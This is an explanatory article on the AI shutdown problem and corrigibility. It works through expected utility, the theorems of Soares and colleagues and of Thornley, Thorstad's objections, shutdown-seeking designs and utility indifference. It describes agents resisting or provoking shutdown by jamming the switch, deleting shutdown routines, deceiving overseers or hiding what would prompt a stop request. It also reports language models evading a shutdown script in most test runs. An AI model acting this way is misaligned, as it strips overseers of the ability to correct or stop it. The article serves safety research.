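# Utility functions, self-modification and the outcome pump: decision theory for agents that their overseers can change

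## An agent, an overseer and a switch

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that lets people switch it off or change its goals, without trying to bring about either itself. It is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its standard form in *Corrigibility*. They modelled it with one agent, one button and two moves, and listed what a solution would have to do, but acknowledged that they did not have one.

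*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has beliefs about the world and goals for it, and does whatever it believes will serve those goals best. The overseer is the person or group entitled to switch the agent off or replace its goals. The switch is whatever the overseer uses to do this, such as a button, a typed command or an edit to the agent's code, and a press is any use of the switch, by a person or by something else. Soares and colleagues studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, and so the easiest to define exactly. They did not expect anyone to build their button into a real machine.

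### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, an expected utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each outcome an action might lead to by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the largest sum. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a tutorial on the 2015 paper, illustrates this with casino gambles. One pays $100 if a die shows six and $10 otherwise. Another pays $100 or $10 on the toss of a coin. For a gambler who values every dollar equally, the die is worth (1/6 × 100) + (5/6 × 10) = 25 and the coin is worth (1/2 × 100) + (1/2 × 10) = 55, so the gambler takes the coin.

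Now suppose the casino also gives every visitor $1,000, whatever they play and whether they win or lose. The gambles are then worth 1,025 and 1,055, so the coin is still better by 30. Adding any constant c to the utility of every outcome leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, because the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1 and every action's expected utility therefore changes by exactly c. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes the size of the gaps between actions but not their order. The zero point and the unit of a utility scale are therefore conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

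The constant has to be added to every outcome, though. A thousand dollars paid only on heads would give the gambler a strong reason to want heads, and a bonus added only after the switch is pressed would give the agent a strong reason to want it pressed.

The usual reason for modelling an agent this way is the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, summarises it roughly as saying that an agent either behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities, or is vulnerable to losing resources without gaining anything it values. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles until it runs out of fuel. Modelling agents as expected utility maximisers allows exact derivations, and most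 of the known results start from it, though real systems may be far from this ideal and some proposals for a safe switch deliberately abandon it.

### The default reason to keep one's goals

An expected utility maximiser has a reason to protect its utility function, even if nobody programs that reason in. Steve Omohundro argued this in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* and the accompanying talk. Suppose an arsonist suggests rewriting a book-loving agent as one that burns books. The agent can only judge the suggestion by its current love of books, so it refuses to let a capable book-burner replace a capable book-lover.

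More generally, suppose the agent maximises U and the overseer proposes replacing U with V. Given the same abilities and opportunities, a later self that aims at U will secure at least as much U as one that aims at V, and normally more. The agent gains by blocking the change whenever doing so sacrifices less U than that difference. Shutdown is the extreme case because it leaves no later self aiming at anything. A chess robot, for example, plays no more games once somebody has unplugged it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that such an agent doesn't need a separate goal of survival to have a reason to resist shutdown, because it only has to predict that it will achieve less when off.

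It also doesn't help if the agent understands what its makers meant. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises U and then learns that its programmers had intended V. The agent still uses U to judge the proposed correction, so it rates the correction as a loss.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. First, a utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment at which its stored utility function is zero. Second, storing the function might take so many resources that the agent would do better to delete unused parts. Third, an agent in a conflict might gain by making itself want revenge even when revenge harms it, and letting its opponent see this, because its threat then becomes credible. Omohundro credits this last exception to Carl Shulman. None of the three offers much reassurance to an overseer who wants to use the switch.

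The scope of the argument is disputed. Its defenders call goal preservation "convergent", meaning useful for a very wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals at once, possibly including respect for human preferences, and that an action that serves one goal can set back another. The argument then needs premises about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an intermediate result by J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards preserving those desires but don't guarantee that it will.

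Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality, or taking the means to one's ends, requires an agent to keep its goals. A critic in the online discussion of the paper retells one of their cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she paints nothing. By then she no longer has the goal, so she never neglects a goal while she has it. The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still has the goal and chooses something that defeats it.

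Whether an agent resists changes to its utility function depends on which function it uses to score the future. An agent that scores the whole future by its current function will resist changes to it. If it instead scores each day by the function it will have that day, it has no such reason to resist, but, as another participant observes, it would readily rewrite itself to have goals that are trivially easy to meet. In the model of Soares and colleagues, a single U scores the whole future, so the default reason to resist applies fully. The timing objection is about how many real agents resemble that model.

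Experiments on existing systems do not settle this. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With an explicit instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut down eliminated the resistance. This suggests that the resistance came from unclear instructions at least as much as from a settled reason to stay on.

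An agent that does have the reason can act on it in three ways. It can interfere with the switch, by jamming the button or keeping people away from it. It can remove the shutdown routine, either by deleting it from its own code or by building a successor without one. A successor is any agent or subsystem that the agent creates, including a rewritten version of itself. Finally, it can influence the overseer's choices, by deceiving or pressuring the people who decide whether to press the button. An agent that stands to gain from a press can use the same three routes to cause one.

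The agent can use these routes to get around the obvious fixes. A programmer can add a function that suspends the agent to disk after a press. But if the rest of the code still searches for ways to make paperclips (one of Arbital's examples), and correctly predicts how the function would affect the supply of paperclips, the agent will remove the function as soon as it can edit itself. Soares and colleagues think penalties for deception are no better. The agent would still have a reason to mislead its overseer, and the penalty would reward it for finding methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Writing a better definition of manipulation is also a hard problem. They would prefer a design that never gives the agent a reason to mislead its overseer.

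### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1, makes one observation, o, and then takes a second action, a2. The observation shows whether the button has been pressed and may also contain other information. A utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores the whole sequence.

The agent plans backwards, as a chess player does. For each first action and each observation that might follow, it works out which second action would give the highest U; call that choice A2(a1, o). It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, on the assumption that it will go on to choose that way:

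E[U ; a1] = Σ p(o ; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)), summed over all observations o.

The term p(o ; a1) is the probability of observing o once the agent has taken a1. Suppose that after some first action, the probability of a press is 0.2, and the agent's best second action is worth 4 if there is a press and 10 if there isn't. The first action then has an expected utility of (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 10) = 8.8. Because p(o ; a1) depends on a1, the agent considers any effect its first action would have on the probability of a press, along with the action's other effects, when choosing it.

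The design combines two utility functions, U_N and U_S, into a single U whose maximiser should behave well around the switch. U_N, the normal one, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want. They want a switch because U_N may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. In the simplest version, it equals a high constant if the second action is a shutdown and a low constant otherwise.

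The model takes U_S as given, which Soares and colleagues concede is unrealistic. An agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its heavy machinery the moment someone pressed the shutdown button. If shutting down properly means first dismantling what it has built, parts of the agent may have to run for days.

### What a solution has to do

Soares and colleagues give five conditions, or desiderata, for the combined U. In plain words:

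1. After a press, the agent does best by shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the switch itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent reason to build successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. In every other respect the agent maximises U_N.

The last condition keeps the problem from being trivial. Without it, a useless agent that shut itself down immediately, whatever happened to the switch, would satisfy the other four conditions and count as a solution.

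The shutdown problem is a small part of what Soares and colleagues call corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction in general and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes and builds new systems.

Later writers have shortened the list. Elliott Thornley's 2024 version, as Thorstad restates it, requires an agent to shut down after a press, try neither to prevent nor to cause one, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. It has no separate clause on successors. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he does not assume it would be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions are about to end in catastrophe. That is reasonable for an agent that seeks shutdown to avert harm. But Soares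 and colleagues included the third condition to exclude an agent that scores higher after a press and might deliberately do harm to provoke one.

### Conditioning and intervention

Whether a proposed U meets these conditions often depends on the difference between correlation and causation, which ordinary speech blurs. When the mercury in a barometer falls, a storm often follows, but low air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* traces the example to Richard Jeffrey (1969).

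Suppose the pressure is low on 20% of days. On those days the barometer reads low with probability 0.9 and, independently, a storm comes with probability 0.9. On other days each has probability 0.1, again independently. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the same figures for a different pair of effects with a common cause.) Someone who sees a low reading should work out the conditional probability of a storm, which is the probability of a low reading and a storm together divided by that of a low reading, 0.17 / 0.26, or about 0.65. The barometer is a good guide to the weather, since the probability of a storm after a normal reading is only about 0.12.

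Now suppose somebody forces the barometer to read low by hand. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal link as it was. Judea Pearl writes it as do(). The reading no longer depends on the pressure, so it is not evidence about the pressure, and the probability of a storm given do(low reading) is 0.26, the same as before anyone looked at the barometer. The probability is also 0.26 if the barometer is forced to read normal. According to Woodward (2007), one thing causes another only if the two would still be correlated under some possible intervention on the first.

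A person who dreaded storms and ranked actions only by conditional probability would have a reason to hold up the mercury in a barometer. David Lewis called this "managing the news", which means choosing an act because it is evidence of a good outcome, even though it does not cause that outcome. Causal decision theory avoids this by treating the agent's action as an intervention, while evidential decision theory conditions on the action. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a person who knows they are holding up the mercury will not read it as a sign of anything, so the two calculations then agree.

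In the notation of Soares and colleagues, the semicolon in p(o ; a1) marks the action that the agent takes, and the vertical bar in p(o | no press ; a1) marks conditioning on whether a press occurred. A press resembles a barometer reading because it has causes of its own. Overseers press the switch when something looks wrong, so an agent that learns that no press occurred has learned something encouraging about the rest of the world. It would not learn this from being told only that somebody had wedged the switch in place. The best-known design for a safe switch, which compensates the agent for being shut down, has the agent plan by conditioning on no press. The worry is that the agent would then use the switch as an "outcome pump", an imagined device that makes a chosen outcome happen.

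## Why a fixed payoff for shutdown makes the agent steer the switch

The simplest way to combine U_N and U_S is to use U_N to score outcomes in which no press occurs, and constant payoffs when one does. After a press, the agent gets c for shutting down and a lower constant for carrying on. An agent that sees a press therefore does best by shutting down, whatever the size of c, so the design meets the first of the five conditions. Before the press, however, the fixed payoff can give the agent a reason to influence whether the press occurs.

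Taken alone, U_S ranks actions the same way for every c above the lower constant. But the splice puts shutdown and ordinary success on one scale, so c determines how much shutdown is worth relative to ordinary success. The agent has a reason to prevent presses if c is too low and to cause them if c is too high. An agent that acts on either reason steers the switch, meaning it accepts some loss to make a press less or more likely.

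### Theorems 1 and 2

Soares and colleagues proved both halves of this claim in the three-step model. Let v(a) be the value, under U_N, of taking first action a and then acting as well as possible when no press occurs. Let q(a) be the probability of no press after a. The expected utility of a is then

E[U ; a] = q(a) × v(a) + (1 − q(a)) × c.

Theorem 1 compares a default action, a*, with a resisting action, a−, such as locking the door to the control room. Resisting has a cost under U_N, so v(a−) is lower than v(a*) by some amount χ. It also raises the probability of no press by some amount δ. Subtracting one expected utility from the other gives

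E[U ; a−] − E[U ; a*] = δ × (v(a−) − c) − q(a*) × χ.

The first term is the agent's gain from getting v(a−) instead of c in the extra cases where it avoids a press. The second is the cost of resisting in the cases where no press would have occurred anyway. The difference is positive, and the agent resists, exactly when

c < v(a−) − q(a*) × χ / δ.

So for any pair of actions like this there is a threshold for c, and below it the agent prefers to resist.

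Theorem 2 is the mirror image. A provoking action, a+, also costs χ under U_N but lowers the probability of no press by δ. The same subtraction gives δ × (c − v(a+)) − q(a*) × χ, so the agent provokes a press exactly when

c > v(a+) + q(a*) × χ / δ.

The theorems do not define manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to make a new subsystem obey shutdown commands, which might reassure its programmers and make them less likely to press the switch. That action has the form of a−, but nobody would object to it. Some manipulative actions don't have this form, but the proofs need only one harmful action that does.

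### The gap between resisting and provoking

Suppose the default action is worth 100 under U_N and leads to a press with probability 0.5. Resisting is worth 90 and leads to a press with probability 0.1. Provoking is also worth 90, but leads to a press with probability 0.9. The expected utilities are 50 + 0.5c for the default, 81 + 0.1c for resisting and 9 + 0.9c for provoking.

| Payoff c | Default | Resisting | Provoking | The agent's choice |
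|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 86 | 54 | Resist |
| 90 | 95 | 90 | 90 | Default |
| 110 | 105 | 92 | 108 | Provoke |

The agent resists shutdown when c is below 77.5, provokes it when c is above 102.5, and leaves the switch alone in between.

The gap extends 22.5 below 100 but only 2.5 above it, because the agent loses points for manipulation only when no press occurs. After a press it gets c, however badly it behaved beforehand. A resisting agent therefore loses its 10 points 90% of the time, while a provoking agent loses them only 10% of the time. An agent that could guarantee a press would never lose them, so it would provoke one for any c above 100, however much damage it did by the standards of U_N.

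If resisting and provoking each reduce the agent's utility by 1 point instead of 10, the gap narrows, with thresholds at 97.75 and 100.25. As the reduction approaches zero, both thresholds approach 100. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest setting c equal to the highest U_N available without a press, which is 100 here. The agent then has no reason to steer in either direction, but if it can guarantee a press, it also has no reason to avoid doing so, since doing its job and forcing a shutdown are both worth exactly 100.

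The right value of c also changes while the agent is running. Suppose the agent wins a lottery, as in an example from Soares and colleagues, and everything it might do without a press becomes worth 50 more. The thresholds rise to 127.5 and 152.5, so a payoff of 100 is now low enough that resisting is worthwhile. If its prospects instead fall by 50, the thresholds drop to 27.5 and 52.5, and the same payoff leads it to provoke a press to escape the loss. Few programmers could predict all these changes and schedule the payoff in advance. The compensating term in utility indifference is meant to adjust the payoff automatically as the agent's prospects change.

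### Thornley's first theorem

The problem can arise even without expected utility maximisation and its single numerical scale. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems from much weaker assumptions. His agents have preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions up to the agent's shutdown, and the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. An agent "weakly prefers" one lottery to another if it regards the first as at least as good as the second.

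The First Theorem concerns an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Preventing lowers the probability of a press and causing raises it, and the choice changes nothing else about what follows. A press shuts the agent down immediately. Thornley makes six assumptions:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
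2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step in each state it might reach, and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to prevent a press, tried to cause one or left the button alone. It may still care whether a press occurs.
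4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

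Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers staying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. All three options lead to the same two prospects, staying on or shutting down, apart from the record of what the agent did to the button. The third and fourth assumptions make that record irrelevant to the agent. By Backward Induction, the agent can treat each option as a gamble between the two prospects, and by Better Chances, it chooses the gamble with the best chance of the prospect it prefers. Transitivity links these comparisons, and Option Set Independence ensures that they hold whatever other options are available.

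Manipulation carries no penalty in this setting, so the theorem corresponds to the limiting case of the worked example, where the safe gap shrinks to a single point. The agent leaves the button alone only if it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. The next question is how often a useful agent can be indifferent.

### Preferences between short and long trajectories

The Second Theorem implies that the agent can't often be indifferent about whether its shutdown button is pressed. The theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires that for any two lotteries the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. This rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where the agent regards neither option as at least as good as the other. A preferential gap can survive a small improvement to one of the options, whereas any improvement turns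 indifference into a preference.

Suppose an agent satisfies these three conditions and has no preference between X and Y. Completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that if it prefers some option Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y, and if it prefers X to Z, it also prefers Y to Z. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts. It might discover between zero and five facts before shutdown, which can come early or late. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least when shutdown comes at the same time. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two facts with a late one. It prefers three late facts to two late facts, so it must prefer three late facts to three early ones. The same reasoning shows that it can be indifferent between each early-shutdown trajectory and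 at most one late-shutdown trajectory. Of the 36 possible pairs of early and late trajectories, the agent can lack a preference in at most six, so it has one in at least 30.

Thornley acknowledges that real agents need not have such tidy preferences, but an agent that makes many distinctions between trajectories of the same length will still have many preferences between trajectories of different lengths. A fixed payoff c has the same problem, because it can equal the value of only one level of ordinary success.

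### Patience and shutdownability

The First Theorem doesn't account for the resources that manipulation uses. An agent that spends an hour jamming a button has an hour less for its work. Thornley calls this a resource-preserving reason to leave the button alone, and his Third Theorem shows why it may not be enough.

Here he assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, and also that a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. He adds Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same utility at every step and a press at the same time. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for a trajectory with utility i now and j later, and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ for one that a press cuts short after i. (Thornley allows further steps before, between and after these, but they don't affect the argument.) The agent is patient about a particular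 trade-off if

- it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, so that it gives up e now to gain ke later; and
- it prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so that it refuses to gain e now at the price of le later.

By Completeness, the agent either weakly prefers staying on with ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩ or prefers the shutdown. If it weakly prefers staying on, Transitivity implies that it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it will give up e now to avoid the later press. If it prefers the shutdown, it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it will give up e now to cause the press. An indifferent agent will do either, depending on which trade it faces.

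Suppose a fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It is also indifferent between shutting down right after the first step and running for a second step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second over discovering 50 facts at the first and then shutting down. The agent will therefore prevent the button press even if doing so uses up the resources that would have produced the 50 facts.

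The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now for a later gain of a given size. This is Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdownability. Designers could train an impatient agent by discounting later rewards, but impatience also makes an agent less useful. An agent with no patience would maximise utility at the next step and ignore everything after it. Because each action begins a new step, Thornley expects that such an agent would appear to be "flailing wildly". A designer who relies on moderate impatience has to make sure that steering the switch always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

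An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so each assumption points to a possible way of designing such an agent. Some violations look useless, because an agent without Backward Induction doesn't plan even one step ahead, and one without Better Chances can hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. The compensating term violates Option Set Independence, and Thornley's own proposal drops Completeness.

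The remaining assumption is that the agent does not mind manipulating the button. Trainers could try to instil an aversion to doing so by rewarding the agent for letting a person reach the button and penalising it for getting in the way. Thornley doubts that they could tell how general the resulting aversion was. The agent might have learned to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and could still build a decoy button, make threats or get another agent to block the real button. The aversion might also be too weak to hold if an unusually valuable opportunity arose after training.

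### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad questions whether the First Theorem, whose proof he does not dispute, shows that people would have trouble shutting down an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe, focusing on the assumption about button manipulation. He compares the agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog unconditionally prefers to eat the thing, but given the command it prefers to drop it. Thorstad thinks the theorem describes an agent's unconditional preferences, whereas what matters is what the agent prefers once somebody has asked it to stop.

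He therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's setting, in which a human may request a shutdown. A request can change the agent's beliefs, because it is credible evidence that carrying on could end very badly. Many agents would then prefer to shut down, even if they had no objection to manipulating buttons in itself. After a request, preventing a press would also mean defying someone's expressed wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes would not be indifferent between defying and obeying them, so it would violate Thornley's third assumption.

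Thorstad thinks that using the theorem to argue for catastrophic risk requires assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. This assumption is much stronger than Thornley's premise that agents will not always do what people want. Thorstad compares such agents to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. He adds that trainers need to instil a special aversion to manipulating buttons only if agents would otherwise be inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

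The distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences is sound, but it does less to solve the overseer's problem than the example suggests. The spliced utility function already makes the agent prefer to shut down after a press, yet Theorem 1 shows that an agent with this preference may still prevent the press. Similarly, a dog that always drops food on command has a reason to eat where its owner can't see it. If requests replace presses, an agent that dislikes the prospect of shutdown has a reason to hide whatever would prompt a request. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem forbids preventing requests, so this behaviour would count as a failure.

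An agent with broad enough respect for its overseer would not hide anything either. But its safety would then depend on that respect, and the overseer would need some reason to believe that training had produced it. Thornley and Thorstad have different standards of proof here. Thornley wants assurance that a powerful agent will leave the button alone, and a plausible case that it cares about people would not be enough for him. For Thorstad, a theorem with a doubtful premise is not sufficient evidence that the agent will resist. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues found in *ShutdownMod* (2026) that current language models usually, but not always, stop when told to.

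Thorstad argues only against the First Theorem. The other two do not use its assumption about button manipulation, although Pareto Indifference plays a similar role in the Third. If the agent's dislike of manipulation counts towards its utility at each step, it becomes one more disadvantage that a patient agent may accept. If it doesn't count, Pareto Indifference may fail, and someone persuaded by Thorstad could reject the Third Theorem for that reason. The Second Theorem is unaffected either way, because it concerns only how the agent's preferences relate to one another.

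### Setting the payoff high on purpose

A high payoff for shutdown counts as a mistake in Theorem 2, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes it deliberately. The proposed agent has no U_N, and its only final goal is to be shut down. Overseers get useful work out of it by placing barriers between it and the switch and removing them once it has completed its tasks.

The barriers also act as tripwires. Suppose the overseers worry that the agent might learn to hack. They put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and promise to open the safe in exchange for work. If the agent can't break the lock, it does the work. If it learns how to, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, which shows the overseers that it had learned to hack.

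Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is an easier goal to specify than human flourishing. A programmer might define it as computer usage below some threshold, and reward the agent in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. The agent is also less likely to keep acting after it has succeeded, because once it has shut down it cannot go on checking. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting them or making spares.

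Training could still teach the agent the wrong goal. The agent might come to value pressing the button, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent rewarded for steps towards shutdown mistakes those steps for the goal and stays on to take more of them.

Soares and colleagues object that an agent of this kind would manipulate people into pressing the switch. In the earlier example, with c at 1,000, the default action is worth 550 to the agent and provoking a press is worth 909. If the overseers can reduce the probability that provocation leads to a press from 0.9 to 0.2, provoking is worth only 272 and the agent goes back to work. Goldstein and Robinson take essentially this approach. They regard manipulation as one of many abilities that a badly designed environment might let the agent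 use, and their remedy is to make useful work the easiest route to shutdown.

One difficulty is that overseers would have to leave the agent running when it misbehaved, which is when they most need the switch. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a slow shutdown, in which the overseers cut the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone or hasten its own end, but keep it barely running. This lets them stop the harm without immediately rewarding the agent. If the agent's goal is low computer usage, they would also have to keep usage above the level that counts as success. The method works only if they can make the cut in time, and an agent looking for the quickest way to alarm them might do serious damage first.

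Another suggestion is to use shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to help test the process safely, and then deploy agents with different goals. Users would not have to deal with a machine trying to provoke them, but the deployed agents would have no tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson also expect early failures to be survivable, because an agent that escaped its barriers would switch itself off, and the overseers could then improve the barriers and try again.

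*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version in which shutdown is the agent's primary goal and useful work comes second. The agent starts inside a weak sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what it can affect. A much stronger sandbox surrounds the first, and a simple shutdown button sits between the two walls. Designers try to ensure that any dangerous ability also gives the agent a way through the inner wall. To guard against manipulation, for instance, they might include puzzles about other people's beliefs that are easier than manipulating the human operators. An agent capable of manipulation should then solve a puzzle, reach the button and switch itself off.

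Conitzer does not claim that designers would always get these judgements right. He also worries that each time the valve worked and an agent shut itself down instead of finishing a job, its owners would be tempted to strengthen the inner wall and restart the agent, until an agent became dangerous before it could get through the wall.

Another worry arises if many similar agents are all trying to shut down. An agent that follows evidential decision theory could treat its decision to help the others as evidence that they will help it, and so start acting on their behalf in the world. Functional decision theory, which evaluates the decision procedure that similar agents share, may recommend the same thing. Causal decision theory would not, because helping the others does not cause the agent's own shutdown. Conitzer suggests that specifying that the agent must shut down without help from other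 AIs might remove the incentive.

Even if all this worked, the agent would not be corrigible in the sense of letting its overseer change its goals. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They also concede that their design leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate people into pressing the switch, which utility indifference would remove. They still prefer shutdown-seeking because indifference requires an agent to weigh shutdown against ordinary success precisely, and they expect that to be considerably harder to train.

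## Compensating the agent for being shut down

Any fixed payoff for shutdown soon becomes too high or too low, because the agent's prospects change with its luck and its choices, such as whether to buy a lottery ticket.

Utility indifference replaces the constant with a term that the agent calculates from its own expectations, so that it always expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea in a 2010 technical report, *Utility indifference*. Most later writers discuss a variant from the 2015 paper by Soares, Armstrong and colleagues.

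### The bonus and the penalty

In the three-step model, the combined utility function is

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if no press occurs, and

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if a press occurs,

where the compensating term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press ; a1] − E[U_S | press ; a1].

The first expectation is the average U_N after a1 when nobody presses the switch. The second is the average U_S after a1 when somebody does. The agent calculates both from its own model of the world, so the programmers don't need to know either number. U_S can be any utility function that rewards shutting down, including one that also scores what the agent did beforehand.

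Soares and colleagues call the first part of f a bonus and the second a penalty. After a press, the bonus gives the agent the utility it would have expected without one, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The penalty subtracts the utility the agent expects under U_S, so that it also has no reason to cause a press.

Suppose that after its first action, the agent expects 100 under U_N without a press and 20 under U_S with one. Then f is 100 − 20 = 80, and a press is worth 20 + 80 = 100 to the agent, the same as no press. If the first action had included buying a ticket certain to add 50 points under U_N, the agent would expect 150 without a press. Then f would be 130, and a press would also be worth 150.

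The design needs both the bonus and the penalty. Without the bonus, a press would be worth 20 − 20 = 0 on average, and the agent would expect to lose 100 points from it. Without the penalty, a press would be worth 120, which is 20 more than no press, so the agent would give up as much as 0.4 × 20 = 8 points of U_N to raise the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9.

Thorstad would allow an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions are about to end in catastrophe, but the penalty is still useful for such an agent. Without it, the agent would want the button pressed whether or not anything was going wrong, because it would get 20 extra points.

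### Why the definition is not circular

The definition of f looks circular, because f(a1) depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f.

The circularity disappears because f depends only on the first action, a1. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f(a1) is a fixed number, and adding it to the utility of every remaining option leaves their order unchanged, just as the casino's $1,000 did. After a press, the second action that maximises U_S + f(a1) is therefore the one that maximises U_S. If there is no press, the agent maximises U_N, which doesn't include f. So we can find the best second actions without knowing f, then use them to calculate the two expectations.

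This argument also proves that after a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent with the utility function U_S would (Theorem 3 of Soares and colleagues). If U_S correctly rewards shutting down, the agent shuts down.

The formula requires that a press and no press both have nonzero probability after every first action. If an action made a press certain, calculating the average U_N without a press would mean dividing zero by zero.

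### How the probability of a press cancels out

Let q be the probability that the button is not pressed after a1, and let v = E[U_N | no press ; a1] and s = E[U_S | press ; a1], so that f = v − s. The agent's expected utility then follows in four steps.

1. Splitting the cases by whether a press occurs gives E[U ; a1] = q × E[U | no press ; a1] + (1 − q) × E[U | press ; a1].
2. Without a press, U equals U_N, so the first expectation is v.
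3. With a press, U equals U_S + f, so the second expectation is s + (v − s) = v.
4. The total is therefore q × v + (1 − q) × v = v.

In full, E[U ; a1] = E[U_N | no press ; a1]. The probability q and the agent's expected score under U_S have both cancelled out.

Theorem 4 follows directly. The agent prefers whichever of two first actions has the higher v, however much they differ in the probability of a press, so it will not give up any v to make a press more or less likely.

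In the following example, the agent can take a default action or resist. Resisting lowers U_N by 10 points and cuts the probability of a button press from 0.5 to 0.1.

| | Default | Resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected U_N without a press | 100 | 90 |
| Expected U_S with a press | 20 | 20 |
| Compensating term f | 80 | 70 |
| Expected utility without f | 60 | 83 |
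| Expected utility with f | 100 | 90 |

Adding f makes the agent take the default action instead of resisting. Unlike a fixed payoff, the bonus falls from 100 to 90 when the agent resists, so the agent loses the same 10 points whether or not a press occurs. An agent that could make a press almost certain would also bear the full loss from doing so.

### Ties and side effects

Theorem 4 guarantees only that the agent will not give up utility to change the probability of a button press. It may still change that probability if doing so is useful for some other reason. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials. He concludes that designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures.

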